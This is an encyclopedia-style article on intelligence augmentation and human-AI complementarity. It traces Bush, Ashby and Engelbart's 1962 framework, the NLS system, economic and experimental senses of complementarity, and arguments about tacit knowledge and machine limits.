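# Intelligence augmentation and human-AI complementarity

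## Replacing, assisting and extending human thought: the basic distinctions

Intelligence augmentation is the project of improving people's ability to understand and solve complex problems by redesigning tools, concepts, methods and training together. Since the 1960s, the central tool has usually been a computer. The project developed alongside artificial intelligence (AI), whose founders wanted machines that could solve such problems themselves. Research on human-AI complementarity is narrower, studying when a person and an AI system achieve more together than apart, and who gains. People in these fields use "augment", "automate" and "complement" in several senses, and some of their disagreements are only about terminology.

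### Three aims for a computer

A designer can build a computer system to do a task in a person's place, to help a person do that task, or to let a person do something they couldn't do before. The first is called automation, and the other two, assisting and extending, are both called augmentation. According to MIT Sloan, much corporate use of AI is aimed at automation, with companies looking to get existing tasks done faster, more cheaply or with fewer people.

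An architect checking a building design can illustrate replacing, assisting and extending human thought. The details come from *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), a report to the US Air Force on a kind of computer system that did not yet exist. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the research institute SRI, imagined an architect working at a screen with a computer he called the "clerk". The architect wants to know whether sun glare from the windows could blind a driver on the nearby road. The clerk computes that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

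A program built to automate the architect's work would test every window in the drawings against the path of the sun, move the one that caused a problem and file the result. Nobody would need to know why the window had moved. A program built to assist him would immediately answer a question he would have asked anyway and could have answered by hand in an afternoon, using tables of the sun's position. He would then decide what to do about the window.

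The architect in Engelbart's scene also has a list of the people who will occupy the building and what each does in a day. He follows them through the rooms one at a time, looking at how doors swing and where special lighting might help. The computer then combines all the sequences to show where traffic will be heavy and what the greatest demand on the utilities will be. An architect working on paper could do this in principle, but hardly anyone would for a building of any size, so the computer extends what he can find out about his own design. He can also store the design and the thinking behind it on tape, and a builder or the client can then explore it and attach notes.

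Whether a tool assists or extends a person's thinking depends on the person and the time available. A tool may save an expert an hour on a calculation that a novice could never have done. Engelbart's definition of augmentation covers both assisting and extending, from quicker comprehension to "finding solutions to problems that before seemed insoluble". The economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Building pro-worker AI*, between AI that makes workers more effective at their existing tasks and AI that lets them take on new ones.

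Whether a system automates work also depends on how one divides the work into tasks. The clerk completely automates the glare calculation, which augments the architect's work of designing a building. Claiming that a system augments people and does not automate their work therefore conveys very little unless one names the task.

### Early sources, 1945 to 1962

Vannevar Bush, who directed the US government's scientific research effort in the Second World War, argued in *As We May Think* (1945) that scientists were publishing far more than anyone could use. He gave the example of Gregor Mendel's laws of genetics, which were lost for a generation because his paper did not reach the few people able to build on it. Bush thought the problem was partly one of indexing, because a library files an item in one place under one heading, whereas a human mind jumps from one item to the next by association.

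Bush's remedy was the memex, an imaginary desk with slanting translucent screens, a keyboard and enough microfilm to hold everything its owner read or wrote. The owner could call up two documents side by side and link them permanently by tapping a key. A chain of such links made a "trail". The owner decided which documents belonged together, and the machine stored and retrieved them. In Bush's example, a reader who wonders why the short Turkish bow outdid the English longbow in the Crusades links an encyclopedia article to a history, adds a side trail on the elasticity of materials, and years later copies the whole trail for a friend's memex.

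Bush based this division on the difference between mature and repetitive thought. "For mature thought there is no mechanical substitute," he wrote, but he saw an opportunity for machines in repetitive thought, by which he meant any thinking that runs for a time along an accepted groove. He included formal logic and much of higher mathematics, leaving the mathematician the intuitive judgment about which manipulations to try.

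W. Ross Ashby was a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In the last chapter of his textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) asked whether intelligence could be amplified, as sound and mechanical power are. An amplifier receives a little of something and emits a lot of it. Usually the output comes from a reservoir, and the input only controls the flow. A crane driver's effort only moves a control handle, while the fuel provides the energy to lift the load. Ashby called this supplementation. Energy is conserved in both the handle and the hoist, but coupling the two stages lets a person with little strength lift a locomotive.

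He then applied the same reasoning to control. His law of requisite variety states, roughly, that a regulator can cancel only as much variety in the disturbances it faces as it has in its own responses. The law rules out direct magnification of control, as the conservation of energy does for power, but it allows supplementation. Suppose someone wants to keep a water bath at a fixed temperature for a year, and it needs correcting 100 times a day. Each of the 36,500 corrections is a choice between warmer and cooler, which is one bit. If the owner can design a thermostat by making 1,000 bits' worth of choices, and the thermostat then makes all 36,500 corrections, the amplification is about 36. The difference comes partly from the people who made the components and partly from the bath, whose temperature acts directly on the thermostat.

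Ashby observed that solving nearly any puzzle means selecting the right element from a set, and that intelligence tests largely measure how well a child does this. He suggested, but did not claim to have shown, that intellectual power may therefore be nothing more than "power of appropriate selection". If he is right, and if selection can be amplified, then intellectual power can be too.

The person's understanding plays no part in this argument. The thermostat's owner learns nothing about temperature. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification*, a dictionary entry on the term, gives the example of a chess program. If the programmer writes in every good move, the program will be no better than its author. If the program instead examines more alternatives and keeps a record of its successes and failures, it may make better choices than its author could. By Ashby's measure this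 is amplification, even though the programmer plays chess no better than before. Ashby's definition therefore includes much of what others would call automation.

AI got its name in 1955, the year before Ashby's book appeared. Wikipedia's article *Dartmouth workshop* credits the term "artificial intelligence" to *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955). It proposed a two-month study by ten men in the summer of 1956, based on the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. McCarthy and his colleagues wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, improve themselves and "solve kinds of problems now reserved for humans". None of their seven topics for study, which included neural networks, self-improvement and creativity, concerned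 a person working with the machine.

During Engelbart's study, people joked more than once that he was after an "intelligence amplifier". At first he rejected the phrase because it suggested making people more intelligent, and he thought the only hope lay in better matching the intelligence people already have to the problems they face. He changed his mind after concluding that intelligence, in a computer or a brain, comes from organizing simple processes into higher and higher layers. On that view, organizing what a person and their tools can already do into more powerful combinations can amplify intelligence without changing the person's native ability. The amplified intelligence then belongs to the whole H-LAM/T system, Engelbart's term for a human together with the language, artifacts and methodology in which he or she is trained.

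Engelbart means something different from Ashby, whose controller draws extra power from an outside reservoir and can set the thermostat and leave. In Engelbart's system, the extra power comes from organization, and the person has to stay involved because the system is supposed to produce, among other things, that person's own understanding.

### AI and human-computer interaction as research fields

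AI is also the name of a field of study, and a field can include work with different aims. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of the 2023 model curriculum for computer science degrees, defines the field by its problems, which are difficult or impractical to solve with traditional algorithms and often resemble problems thought to require human intelligence. This definition covers both systems that work alone and systems that assist a person. A route-finding algorithm, for example, counts as AI whether it runs in a driverless car or on a driver's phone.

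Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the field that studies and designs how people use computers. ACM's *Human-Computer Interaction (HCI)*, part of the 2013 version of the same curriculum, covers designing interactions between human activities and the systems that support them, and building interfaces. Because these interactions involve people, HCI has to deal with cultural, social, organizational, cognitive and perceptual questions that a specialist in search algorithms can mostly ignore.

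People in either field may aim for intelligence augmentation. In *Intelligence Augmentation*, Zhou, Paul and colleagues (2021) distinguish it from AI by whether people or machines get smarter, and note that the underlying technology overlaps. Their definition is narrower than Engelbart's in one respect, since they refer to raising human ability with information technology, while he considered new concepts, working methods and training as important as the equipment.

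### Three meanings of "complement"

"Complementarity" most often refers to filling a partner's gaps. Bush's split between creative and repetitive thought is an early example, and the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider based his "man-computer symbiosis" of 1960 on a similar split. Zhou and colleagues assign computing, recording and routine work to machines, and abstract reasoning and creative work to people. They judged that humans generally surpass machines in linguistic, interpersonal and creative intelligence.

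Lists of this kind go out of date quickly. The strongest AI systems of December 2026 can complete programming jobs that would take a skilled engineer a day or more, and they have settled mathematical questions that had been open for generations. According to *AI and the Economy* (2026), earlier machines mostly replaced physical effort and complemented human thinking, whereas AI increasingly replaces the thinking itself. Much of the literature on complementarity assumed weaker machines, so an argument that depends on a particular limitation needs checking against current systems.

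Researchers who run experiments usually use "complementarity" in a different sense, to mean that the person and the AI together score higher than either does alone. The stricter name for this is human-AI synergy. Suppose an architect working alone catches 70 of the 100 faults in a set of designs, and a program working alone catches 85. If the architect catches 80 with the program, that is better than the architect alone but not synergy, because the program alone would have caught more. Catching 90 would be synergy. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, call an improvement over the human alone "human augmentation". This is much less than Engelbart had in mind, since a person can score better on one task without understanding anything better.

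Filling gaps does not guarantee a higher joint score. The architect may be good at spotting awkward staircases and the program good at spotting glare, but the pair gains only if the architect defers to the program on glare and overrules it on staircases. He may do the reverse. The gaps can also be smaller than they look. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that human and machine judgments may be correlated because both draw on the same literature and datasets. In the mathematical model of *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a higher joint score is possible only if the AI, as it improves, becomes strong enough to help the person before it becomes strong enough to replace them.

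Economists say that AI complements labor if more or better AI raises the value of what people contribute. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), when AI complements labor, a larger stock of AI raises the marginal product of labor (the output that one more unit of work adds), and the wage rises with it. If the degree to which AI can substitute for labor exceeds a threshold, a larger stock lowers both.

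Economic complementarity can hold even where the AI is better at every task. If cheap, excellent checking leads more people to commission buildings, an hour of the architect's time with a client may become more valuable, even though the program is better at all the design work. Complementarity can also fail where the team performs well. The architect and the program might catch more faults together than either would alone, but if the work takes a tenth of the hours, demand for architects could shrink. Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable. The economist Joshua Gans finds a tension in this account. In *wtf is pro worker ai*, he argues that expertise commands a price partly because it is scarce, so an AI that expands what many workers can do may make each one more capable but their skill cheaper.

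## Engelbart's 1962 framework for augmenting human intellect

Engelbart wrote his 1962 report to win support for a research program. He defined augmenting human intellect as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it well enough for their needs, and find solutions. He had in mind the problems of diplomats, executives, lawyers, scientists and designers, which might last twenty minutes or twenty years. He wanted a whole way of working that combined hunches and trial and error with formal notation and electronic equipment, rather than "isolated clever tricks that help in particular situations".

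Engelbart thought the means people worked with probably limited their effectiveness at intellectual work more than their intelligence did. Engineers could redesign those means, and he saw no reason why the gains should not be comparable to those in personal travel since the days of horses and sailboats. He called this a hypothesis, and the first goal of his proposed program was to test it.

### A person with tools, language, methods and training

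Engelbart started from how little anyone can do unaided. People act on the world through a few kinds of movement and learn about it through limited senses, and nobody can understand a complex situation just by looking at it. Someone from a society without cars, with the same natural abilities as any driver, could not drive through city traffic, but could learn to in small steps. Every culture has developed ways of organizing small steps into large accomplishments. Engelbart called these augmentation means and divided them into four classes:

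- Artifacts are physical objects that people design for comfort, for handling materials or for handling symbols.
- Language is the way a person divides the world into concepts, together with the symbols that the person attaches to those concepts and thinks with.
- Methodology consists of the methods, procedures and strategies with which a person organizes work toward a goal.
- Training brings a person's skill with the other three to the point where they work in practice.

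The H-LAM/T system is a person together with their language, artifacts, methodology and training. On this view, an educated adult who has never used a computer is already heavily augmented by writing, arithmetic, filing systems and the habit of holding meetings. A computer is one more addition to this system, and its value depends on how it fits with the other parts.

Engelbart described what such a system can do as a hierarchy of capabilities. Organizing a committee may include writing a memo, writing each letter of the memo takes several pencil strokes, and each stroke takes several muscle movements. He sorted the processes into three categories. Explicit-human processes happen entirely within the person, as when someone recalls a name. Explicit-artifact processes happen entirely within the tool, as when a typewriter's linkage moves after someone presses a key. Composite processes combine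 the two, and he thought that nearly everything professionals do in a working day is composite.

Engelbart used the example of writing an office memo, which involves planning it, developing the subject matter, composing the text, producing the copy and distributing it. For a one-paragraph memo, the writer may do the first three steps mentally and need equipment only for the last two. For a complicated memo, the writer may need pencil and paper from the start and go through several plans and drafts. Because the same step can be explicit-human for one memo and composite for another, a fixed list of the steps a person does unaided would often be wrong.

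Somebody also has to put the steps in order, notice when a draft has outgrown its plan, and go back. Engelbart called this ability the executive capability. It may come from strategy and learned method, or from habit, prejudice and intuition. He pictured the hierarchy as a network of contractors, each of whom plans a job, writes specifications, hires subcontractors and supervises them, while only those at the bottom do production work. In an H-LAM/T system one person does all these jobs in turn, so keeping track of the plan takes attention away from the problem. The burden grows when the person changes the plan midway, as people usually do with hard problems, because every contractor further down the hierarchy then needs new specifications. Engelbart expected significant gains from a computer even if it helped only with this executive work.

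For eight years, Engelbart had kept his notes on small cards, one thought to a card, with notches along the edges so that he could pick out the cards on a topic with a needle. He once tried to use them to write a memo about a research project. The cards fell into three groups, on what the memo should accomplish, how to organize it and what to put in it, and each group soon divided again. Copying phrases from card to card was tedious, and he had no convenient way to record which thought had led to which. Keeping track of the cards left him too little attention for the memo. This is only one man's experience, but it is among the few things in the 1962 report that are based on observation.

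### How a change in one skill spreads: the writing machine

The card exercise made Engelbart want a device that could copy strings of words. He also uses an imaginary machine of this kind as his main example of how change spreads through a capability hierarchy. It is a fast electric typewriter that prints each character with a hidden code in its ink and shape. When the writer passes a stylus, held like a pencil, over a printed line, the stylus reads the code and the machine types the line again, much like modern copy and paste. The machine also stores what the stylus has read, so the writer can sweep over a passage quickly and let the typing catch up.

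The machine's direct benefit is that it saves some retyping. If old passages take almost no effort to reuse, a writer can also assemble a trial draft from rearranged pieces of earlier ones, typing new sentences in between. The first draft can then be an outpouring of thoughts in any order, because the writer can quickly reorder it if it becomes tangled. This lets the writer follow more complicated lines of thought before having to simplify them.

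Beyond drafting, easily updated records make it practical to keep special files that current work both draws on and adds to. These files make more elaborate procedures possible, so a change in the low-level skill of copying also changes how a person organizes a project.

Engelbart held that changes also spread downward, when a new high-level capability creates a use for some low-level ability that people had but did not need. The writing machine can illustrate this, though he did not use it that way himself. A typist has always been able to put a code word at the head of each paragraph but has seldom had a reason to. Once the typist keeps files of reusable passages, code words make the passages easy to find, and the habit becomes worth acquiring.

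Most of the benefit in this example comes only after the person reorganizes the work, which the machine does not do for them. Engelbart thought this reorganization happens slowly in an ordinary market, because equipment improves and people adjust their habits only a little at a time. He wanted a research group to speed this up by exploring the equipment and the habits together.

If Engelbart was right, an experimenter who lends people a new tool for an afternoon and times them on a familiar task will measure the time saved on retyping but miss the larger effect, which comes from users changing their methods. But the same reasoning makes the framework hard to refute, because when a tool disappoints, its supporters can always answer that users have not changed their methods yet.

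### Why the whole system has the amplified intelligence

Engelbart credits the amplified intelligence to the whole H-LAM/T system, not to the person, and he begins his argument with a computer doing a complex job. A programmer can show that the job consists of statements in a language such as COBOL, that each statement stands for several lesser functions, and that these consist of basic machine commands. A machine designer can show how registers and an adder carry out the commands. A logic designer and a circuit engineer can continue the explanation down to transistors and resistors, and physicists can take it further, until nobody can explain the next layer.

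Engelbart concluded that intelligence is spread through the whole hierarchy and depends on organization, with no single part containing it. He called "synergism" the "most likely candidate" for the source of intelligence, borrowing the word from biology, where it means cooperation in which the total effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects. He thought the same held for people, whose intelligence must come from the organization of nerve cells that are not intelligent individually.

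Evolution produced the first layers of this organization, and culture has been adding more ever since through words, numbers, tools and procedures. Engelbart thought computers could be used to build further layers.

This argument by analogy makes it plausible that good organization can produce intelligence from simpler parts, but designers can't use it to work out which organization is good. Many committees, for example, are organized in ways that make them less sensible than their members. Engelbart accepted that no existing theory could predict how well a whole system would perform, and concluded that designers would have to experiment.

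The argument also leaves open whether the person becomes more or less able to work without the tools. A system that gave its user correct answers but no understanding would achieve only part of what Engelbart meant by augmentation.

### The pencil and the brick

Engelbart suspected that tools affect language and thought as well as working methods. He described three stages in the growth of human thinking and proposed a fourth. In the first, people handle concepts without words. For example, someone letting a door swing shut pictures the person behind them carrying hot coffee and pastries, and reaches back to stop the door. In the second, people think with symbols. A shepherd with twenty-seven sheep can remember the number and count them instead of recalling what each one looks like. In the third, people move some of their symbols outside the head, using a stick and sand or a pencil and paper.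 In the fourth, a computer would store, rearrange and transform symbols in front of a person, at the person's direction.

Engelbart gave his reason for the third and fourth stages in *Letter to Vannevar Bush and Program On Human Effectiveness*, a summary of his program that he sent to Bush in 1962. He wrote that people's memory and visualization are too limited to solve most real problems in their heads, so they need symbols they can see and rearrange.

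The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf had argued that the structure of a culture's language limits how its members see the world. Engelbart added what he called the Neo-Whorfian hypothesis, that the means by which people manipulate symbols outside their heads directly affect both their language and their capacity for intellectual work as these evolve. If both hypotheses are right, a new writing tool would affect thought both directly and through language.

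Engelbart considered the objection that a language will adapt if people often need to express something difficult. He replied that modern readers could still follow Shakespeare's plays, so English had changed far less since then than daily life had. He therefore doubted that inherited English was the best possible aid to thinking.

To explore the hypothesis, Engelbart first considered imagining a better tool, then found it simpler to make a tool worse. He imagined that people had evolved with the same brains in a world where the neatest writing instrument was as unwieldy as a brick. He and his colleagues fastened a pencil to a brick, wrote with it, and compared the results with typing and ordinary pencil writing. With the brick, they wrote more slowly and less precisely, and they had to write larger when they hurried. Writing the passage twice tired an untrained hand and arm.

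He then asked what civilization would have been like with only such pencils. Commerce and government depend on records, so he expected they would have taken a different form. The labor of calculating and writing out long arguments would have discouraged people from experimenting with sophisticated ideas. Symbols would probably have taken much less movement to write.

Engelbart claimed only slight, intuitive support for his hypothesis from this, and he was right to be cautious. The trial showed that a brick makes handwriting worse, but it did not measure any effect on language or thought, and he only imagined the effects on civilization. He knew he had not proved the hypothesis and adopted it "for the sake of discussion".

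*A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963), a shorter version of the 1962 framework for publication, omits the brick example. It keeps a second thought experiment, about a cheap portable device that could find and display a dictionary definition in under three seconds. Engelbart asked how the device might have changed vocabulary, education and the way organizations apply their rules. Most people now carry something close to it, but so much else has changed with it that its effect on language would be hard to isolate.

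The rest of the framework does not depend on the hypothesis. The writing machine example assumes only that people change their methods when a tool makes new ones practical, which is a much weaker claim than that the tool changes their language.

### Regeneration, and why programmers came first

Engelbart expected improvements in an H-LAM/T system to lead to further improvements. Someone with better procedures for arranging text and diagrams can work out clearer concepts, which help them understand the problem better. They can then use that understanding to devise and manage more powerful procedures. Engelbart called this cycle regeneration, and complained that most people who first considered computers as aids to thought pictured only a single pass through it.

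The total gain from regeneration depends on how much of each improvement carries over to the next pass. Suppose the first pass adds 10 percentage points to a group's effectiveness and each later pass adds half as much as the one before. The gains of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on approach a total of 20 points. If each pass instead adds as much as the last, the total grows without limit. Engelbart thought that the early research "could probably spiral upwards indefinitely", but he gave no estimate of the carry-over.

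Engelbart built the cycle into his research plan. The researchers would be making tools for people who solve complex intellectual problems. Since they would be solving such problems themselves, he thought they should make tools for their own use first. Much of their work would be computer programming, so he recommended augmenting programmers before anyone else.

His other reasons were mostly about making the research manageable. A programmer can work on a large, realistic problem alone, without much reference material. Programs have an exact grammar and meaning, so a computer can work with them more easily than with English prose. Programmers are also easier to compare than most other problem solvers, since few other complex designs face a test as strict as "Does it actually work?" Researchers who measure the effects of AI assistance have since found programmers convenient for similar reasons.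 Finally, programmers already used computers and formal methods, so they would find the new techniques less strange than other professionals would.

Engelbart had earlier favored starting with controlled experiments, using trained subjects and careful records. By 1962 he preferred to let four to six energetic people improve their own programming by whatever means they could find, beginning with simple ways of composing and changing text and working up from there. He compared the result to rough scaffolding that lets a builder climb quickly and look around. He thought that if the tools worked, the improvement would be obvious without sophisticated measurement. If no gains were obvious after a year or so, the group should start "incorporating more science".

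This set a deadline of sorts for the hypothesis, which partly answers the worry that nobody could refute it. The plan was still a weak test, better suited to inventing an augmentation system than to measuring how much one helps. Enthusiasts judging tools they made for themselves may credit the tools with gains that came from practice, and the progress of half a dozen willing researchers is a poor guide to how other people would fare.

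In a second phase, one group would keep making tools for the researchers while another turned the best tools into practical systems for outsiders. Engelbart suspected that by then the hardest problem might be getting people to accept and apply the new techniques.

### The clerk and artificial intelligence

Engelbart listed AI among the disciplines from which augmentation research could borrow tools and techniques, along with psychology, display technology, management science and several others. He singled out the lists that Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon used to organize data in their programs for simulating human thought. Each item in such a list contains the location of the next. Engelbart noticed that the trails in Bush's memex were arranged the same way, and he expected programming languages based on these lists to be valuable in augmentation systems.

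Engelbart disagreed with AI researchers mainly over what had to come first. He argued that work on augmentation could begin with the computers of 1962, without waiting for an account of how the mind works or for more intelligent, bigger or faster machines. Researchers could add better machines to the system as they became available.

Engelbart imagined somewhat intelligent machines. A long part of the report is a fictional demonstration, set several years in the future, in which a trained user named Joe shows a visitor how he works. Joe sits at two nearly horizontal screens with a light pen and a set of keys for each hand. He demonstrates how to break an argument into separate statements and link each one to the statements it depends on. The computer can then draw the argument as a network or show only the grounds for one claim. Joe considers ordinary prose poorly suited to arguments because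 it forces a network of ideas into a single line.

As the demonstration goes on, the computer takes on more of the work. Joe and his colleagues call it "the Clerk" and consider it an intelligent helper, though much less intelligent than any person they would hire. It checks new statements for inconsistency and redundancy and points out weaknesses. It also adds labels for the people, who at first had labeled their material so that the computer could navigate it.

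At one point Joe wants a name and a definition for a new category, so he starts a procedure in which the computer asks him a series of questions. For one of them, he marks a point on a scale between two adjectives to show what the concept means to him. After little more than a minute, the computer proposes two names, a way to remember the new one, a list of similar categories and a precise definition. Joe remarks that the computer is "now in the executive seat". He started the procedure and can still change the definition, but the computer decided which question came next. In Engelbart's framework, the executive capability can pass to the machine for a time while the person remains part of the system.

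Joe compares the computer to an inventor's workshop assistant who carries out a complex routine and passes any step he finds too hard to the inventor, with just enough information to complete it. Neither has to understand the routine as a whole. Joe presents this as an advantage, since the inventor can use many more specialized techniques than he could master, but it is in tension with the aim of increasing a person's comprehension. Engelbart also gave Joe ways to inspect a procedure and ask why each part is there, but a user may never use them. The framework does not settle how much of the work a person has to understand.

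Joe also gives the report's most striking figures. He describes people at separate stations working on the same material, duplicating it when two want to change it at once, merging their versions later, and attaching objections exactly where they disagree. He says that three people working this way seem more than three times as effective as one augmented person alone, and perhaps ten times as effective as three similar people without the computer. Both comparisons are fictional. Engelbart had no such team and measured nothing, and the tenfold figure reflects his hopes for the technology. Joe's report that professionals from fields as different as law and biology gained valuable skills after fifteen hours of training is fictional too.

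### The oN-Line System and the question of training

According to *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'*, a page from Engelbart's own institute, SRI and the Air Force jointly funded the original study, and new funding after the report allowed him to establish a research center for augmentation. During the 1960s he and his staff built the oN-Line System (NLS). They used it for their own programs, documents and plans, as he had recommended in 1962.

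NLS stored text as a hierarchy of statements that users could rearrange, link together and view in more or less detail. Users pointed at the screen with a mouse, which the laboratory had invented. With the other hand, they could enter characters and commands by pressing combinations of keys on a five-key keyset.

On December 9, 1968, Engelbart demonstrated NLS at a computer conference in San Francisco, using a link to the computer at his laboratory in Menlo Park. In about ninety minutes, he edited and reorganized text, followed links between documents, and shared a screen with a remote colleague who appeared by video. Much of what the fictional Joe had demonstrated in the 1962 report now existed. Admirers later named the event "the Mother of All Demos".

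The demonstration showed that people could build such a system and that a skilled user could operate it impressively. It did not show whether NLS users solved hard problems better than comparable people without it, which is what Engelbart had set out to test.

The laboratory declined during the 1970s. Several of its researchers left for the new Xerox research center in Palo Alto, which was developing personal computers with graphical screens, while Engelbart remained committed to a shared system for trained teams. Government agencies reduced their funding, and late in the decade SRI transferred NLS to Tymshare, a computing services company, which marketed the system as Augment.

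Looking back on his career in *The Augmented Knowledge Workshop*, Engelbart named his framework, more than any technology, science or business model, as the main cause of whatever was unique in his work. His institute's *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'* describes later research and the computer market as falling far short of the potential he had shown. It also credits his research with proving the basics of the framework, but the demonstration does not support so strong a claim.

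Critics often say that NLS was too demanding because users had to learn a large set of commands and, for full speed, the chords of the keyset. Engelbart replied that ease of first use is the wrong standard for a tool that someone will use for years. He often pointed out that a tricycle is easier to learn than a bicycle, but adults ride bicycles because they can go farther and faster.

Engelbart had already used Joe in 1962 to answer a related complaint, that a practical augmentation system should never require its user to write programs. Joe compares this to insisting that the owner of a home workshop should never have to adjust a tool or change a drill size. He says such skills are easy to pick up while learning to use the tools, and they let the owner do much more.

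The reply is partly right. A test that covers only the first hour of use will favor familiar tools, and people do spend years learning to type, read music or write mathematics. But a child on a tricycle can see that people on bicycles go faster, whereas a manager considering NLS had to pay for training before knowing how large the benefit would be. Neither Joe's figures nor the 1968 demonstration could establish its size.

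The later history of the equipment is only partial evidence of whether the whole system was worth learning. The mouse, which takes minutes to learn, spread throughout the world, while the keyset almost disappeared. This suggests that buyers highly valued ease of learning. It does not show that people who mastered the whole system gained too little from it, because the whole system never reached a large market. A fair comparison would follow people for months and account for both the training they needed and the people who gave up.

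Whether long training is worthwhile probably depends on the user. Months of practice may make sense for a team that works on hard problems every day, but not for someone who opens the program twice a year. Engelbart wrote in 1962 that some research situations might rule out any change that requires extensive retraining, while in others years of retraining could be acceptable.

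## Whether machine intelligence leaves out parts of human intelligence

Engelbart's case for augmentation did not depend on any limit to what machines could do. Other writers have wanted to keep people involved because they believed that machine intelligence lacks something human intelligence has. None of them sets out the whole argument in steps, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Human intelligence has several distinct dimensions.
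2. AI researchers took one of them, the exact application of rules to well-defined problems, for the whole.
3. Machines built on that view lack the other dimensions.
4. The lack will last.
5. People must therefore supply what is missing.

Each step needs its own evidence. A claim about what machines lack can also be true in one decade and false in the next, so it matters which machines an author had in mind.

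### One general ability or several

Psychologists have disagreed for more than a century about whether intelligence is one thing. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, even dissimilar ones, and he proposed a single general ability behind them all. In the 1930s Louis Thurstone thought that about seven separate abilities explained test scores better, among them verbal comprehension, number, memory and spatial visualization. Those abilities also turned out to correlate with one another. Most researchers who work with test scores now accept a general factor with broad abilities beneath it and narrower skills beneath those. In 1983 Howard Gardner went further than Thurstone and counted musical, bodily and interpersonal abilities as separate intelligences. Many teachers like his list, but test data give it little support.

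The argument about machines doesn't depend on Gardner being right. The general factor describes how people differ from one another, and a machine can have one ability without the others that usually accompany it in people. A pocket calculator, for example, is better at arithmetic than anyone alive and can do nothing else. For the same reason, a list of abilities drawn from human test scores is a poor guide to which abilities a particular machine will have and which it will lack, so people have to test the machine to find out.

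### The view of intelligence as applying rules

In *AI and HCI* (2009), Jonathan Grudin, an HCI researcher who had spent years working in AI groups, contrasts two conceptions of human intelligence. In one, intelligence means following exact rules without mistakes, which computers are ideally suited to do. Turing, McCarthy, Minsky and other founders of AI began as mathematicians, and many were logicians. Mathematicians build a great deal from a few axioms by repeatedly applying a few rules, and ambiguity suggests an error to a logician. Chess and checkers also consist of a few rules and a few kinds of object, so it isn't surprising that theorem proving and board games became favorite research topics.

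Grudin associates the other conception with HCI. On this view, much of human intelligence is coping with ambiguity and imprecise statements, and people spend their lives learning when to avoid logic and still be right. HCI researchers test their designs on people early and often because they don't expect formal rules to predict what people will do.

McCarthy recalled that Newell and Simon were the only early participants who studied human behavior. The others wanted to get away from it and treat the computer as a tool for solving certain classes of problems. McCarthy concluded that AI had begun "as a branch of computer science and not as a branch of psychology". Grudin doesn't object to that goal, but he thinks the trouble began when researchers equated skill at those problems with intelligence and assumed that the rest was a small step away. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines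 would be able to do any work a man can do. Even Newell and Simon, who did study people, predicted in 1957 that within ten years most psychological theories would take the form of computer programs or statements about programs.

This fairly describes the dominant school, but not every researcher. McCarthy and his colleagues had already listed neural networks, self-improvement and creativity among their topics in 1955. Soon afterward, Frank Rosenblatt trained a device called the perceptron to sort patterns without anyone writing rules for it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described its defeat in a 1988 essay, which the journal issue *Mind &lt;&gt; Computer* (1995) reprints. In 1969, Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert, whose laboratory competed with the perceptron projects for money, published a mathematical analysis of what single-layer perceptrons could not do.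 Most AI researchers concluded that networks of every kind had no future. The Dreyfus brothers thought it had been too early to reject either approach, since both had solved only easy problems.

Minsky himself considered logic a small part of the many ways people chain ideas together. So at most, one can say that AI researchers worked mainly with explicit rules and symbols from the 1960s to the 1980s. They neglected another available idea, from which most of today's systems descend.

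### Tacit knowledge, context and background

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, gave the best-known account of what explicit rules leave out. Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." For example, cyclists correct a tilt by steering into a curve, and the radius of the curve has to be proportional to *v*²/*α*, where *v* is the speed and *α* is the angle of the tilt. Almost no cyclist knows this formula, and Polanyi (1966) pointed out in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* that a beginner who memorizes it will still fall off.

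People can recognize a face without being able to describe it fully. British police kept a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the likeness was still only one clue among others, even though the same witness might recognize the man at a glance. Polanyi explained such cases by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. People attend to a whole, such as a face or a piece of music, by relying on parts to which they aren't attending. A pianist who starts to concentrate on his fingers may be unable to go on playing.

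Polanyi also had experimental evidence that people can learn something without being able to state it. The psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock at those syllables but couldn't identify them. Polanyi argued that teachers can pass on skills they can't fully put into words, but that the pupil has to discover by his own effort what the teacher could not say.

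None of this shows that machines lack tacit knowledge unless machines can have only the knowledge people give them as explicit statements. That was true of nearly all programs in Polanyi's time.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, written for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus (1965) named three abilities that he thought digital computers could not have: fringe consciousness (a background awareness of things a person isn't attending to), telling what is essential from what is accidental, and tolerating ambiguity.

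Dreyfus illustrated fringe consciousness with a bet on a horse race. A bettor can usually decide from the horse's age, jockey and past results, but the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner. A program that examined every fact that might matter would never finish, while one that ignored most of them would sometimes miss the fact that decided the race. Giving the program a longer list of facts to check would not solve the problem, because in ordinary life there is no limit to the facts that might matter.

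Dreyfus's example of ambiguity was the word "danger" in chess. Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, what a capture would expose, the stage of the game and who is attacking. Some of these depend on which pieces are in danger. A human player makes the idea only as precise as the next move requires. Dreyfus thought a programmer had to choose between a crude definition and a circular one.

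He then divided intelligent activity into four areas, which made his view testable. He expected computers to succeed at rote association and at simple formal systems such as tic-tac-toe. He thought they would make only limited progress on complex formal systems such as chess and difficult mathematics, and would fail at everyday activities with no fixed rules, such as understanding ordinary language.

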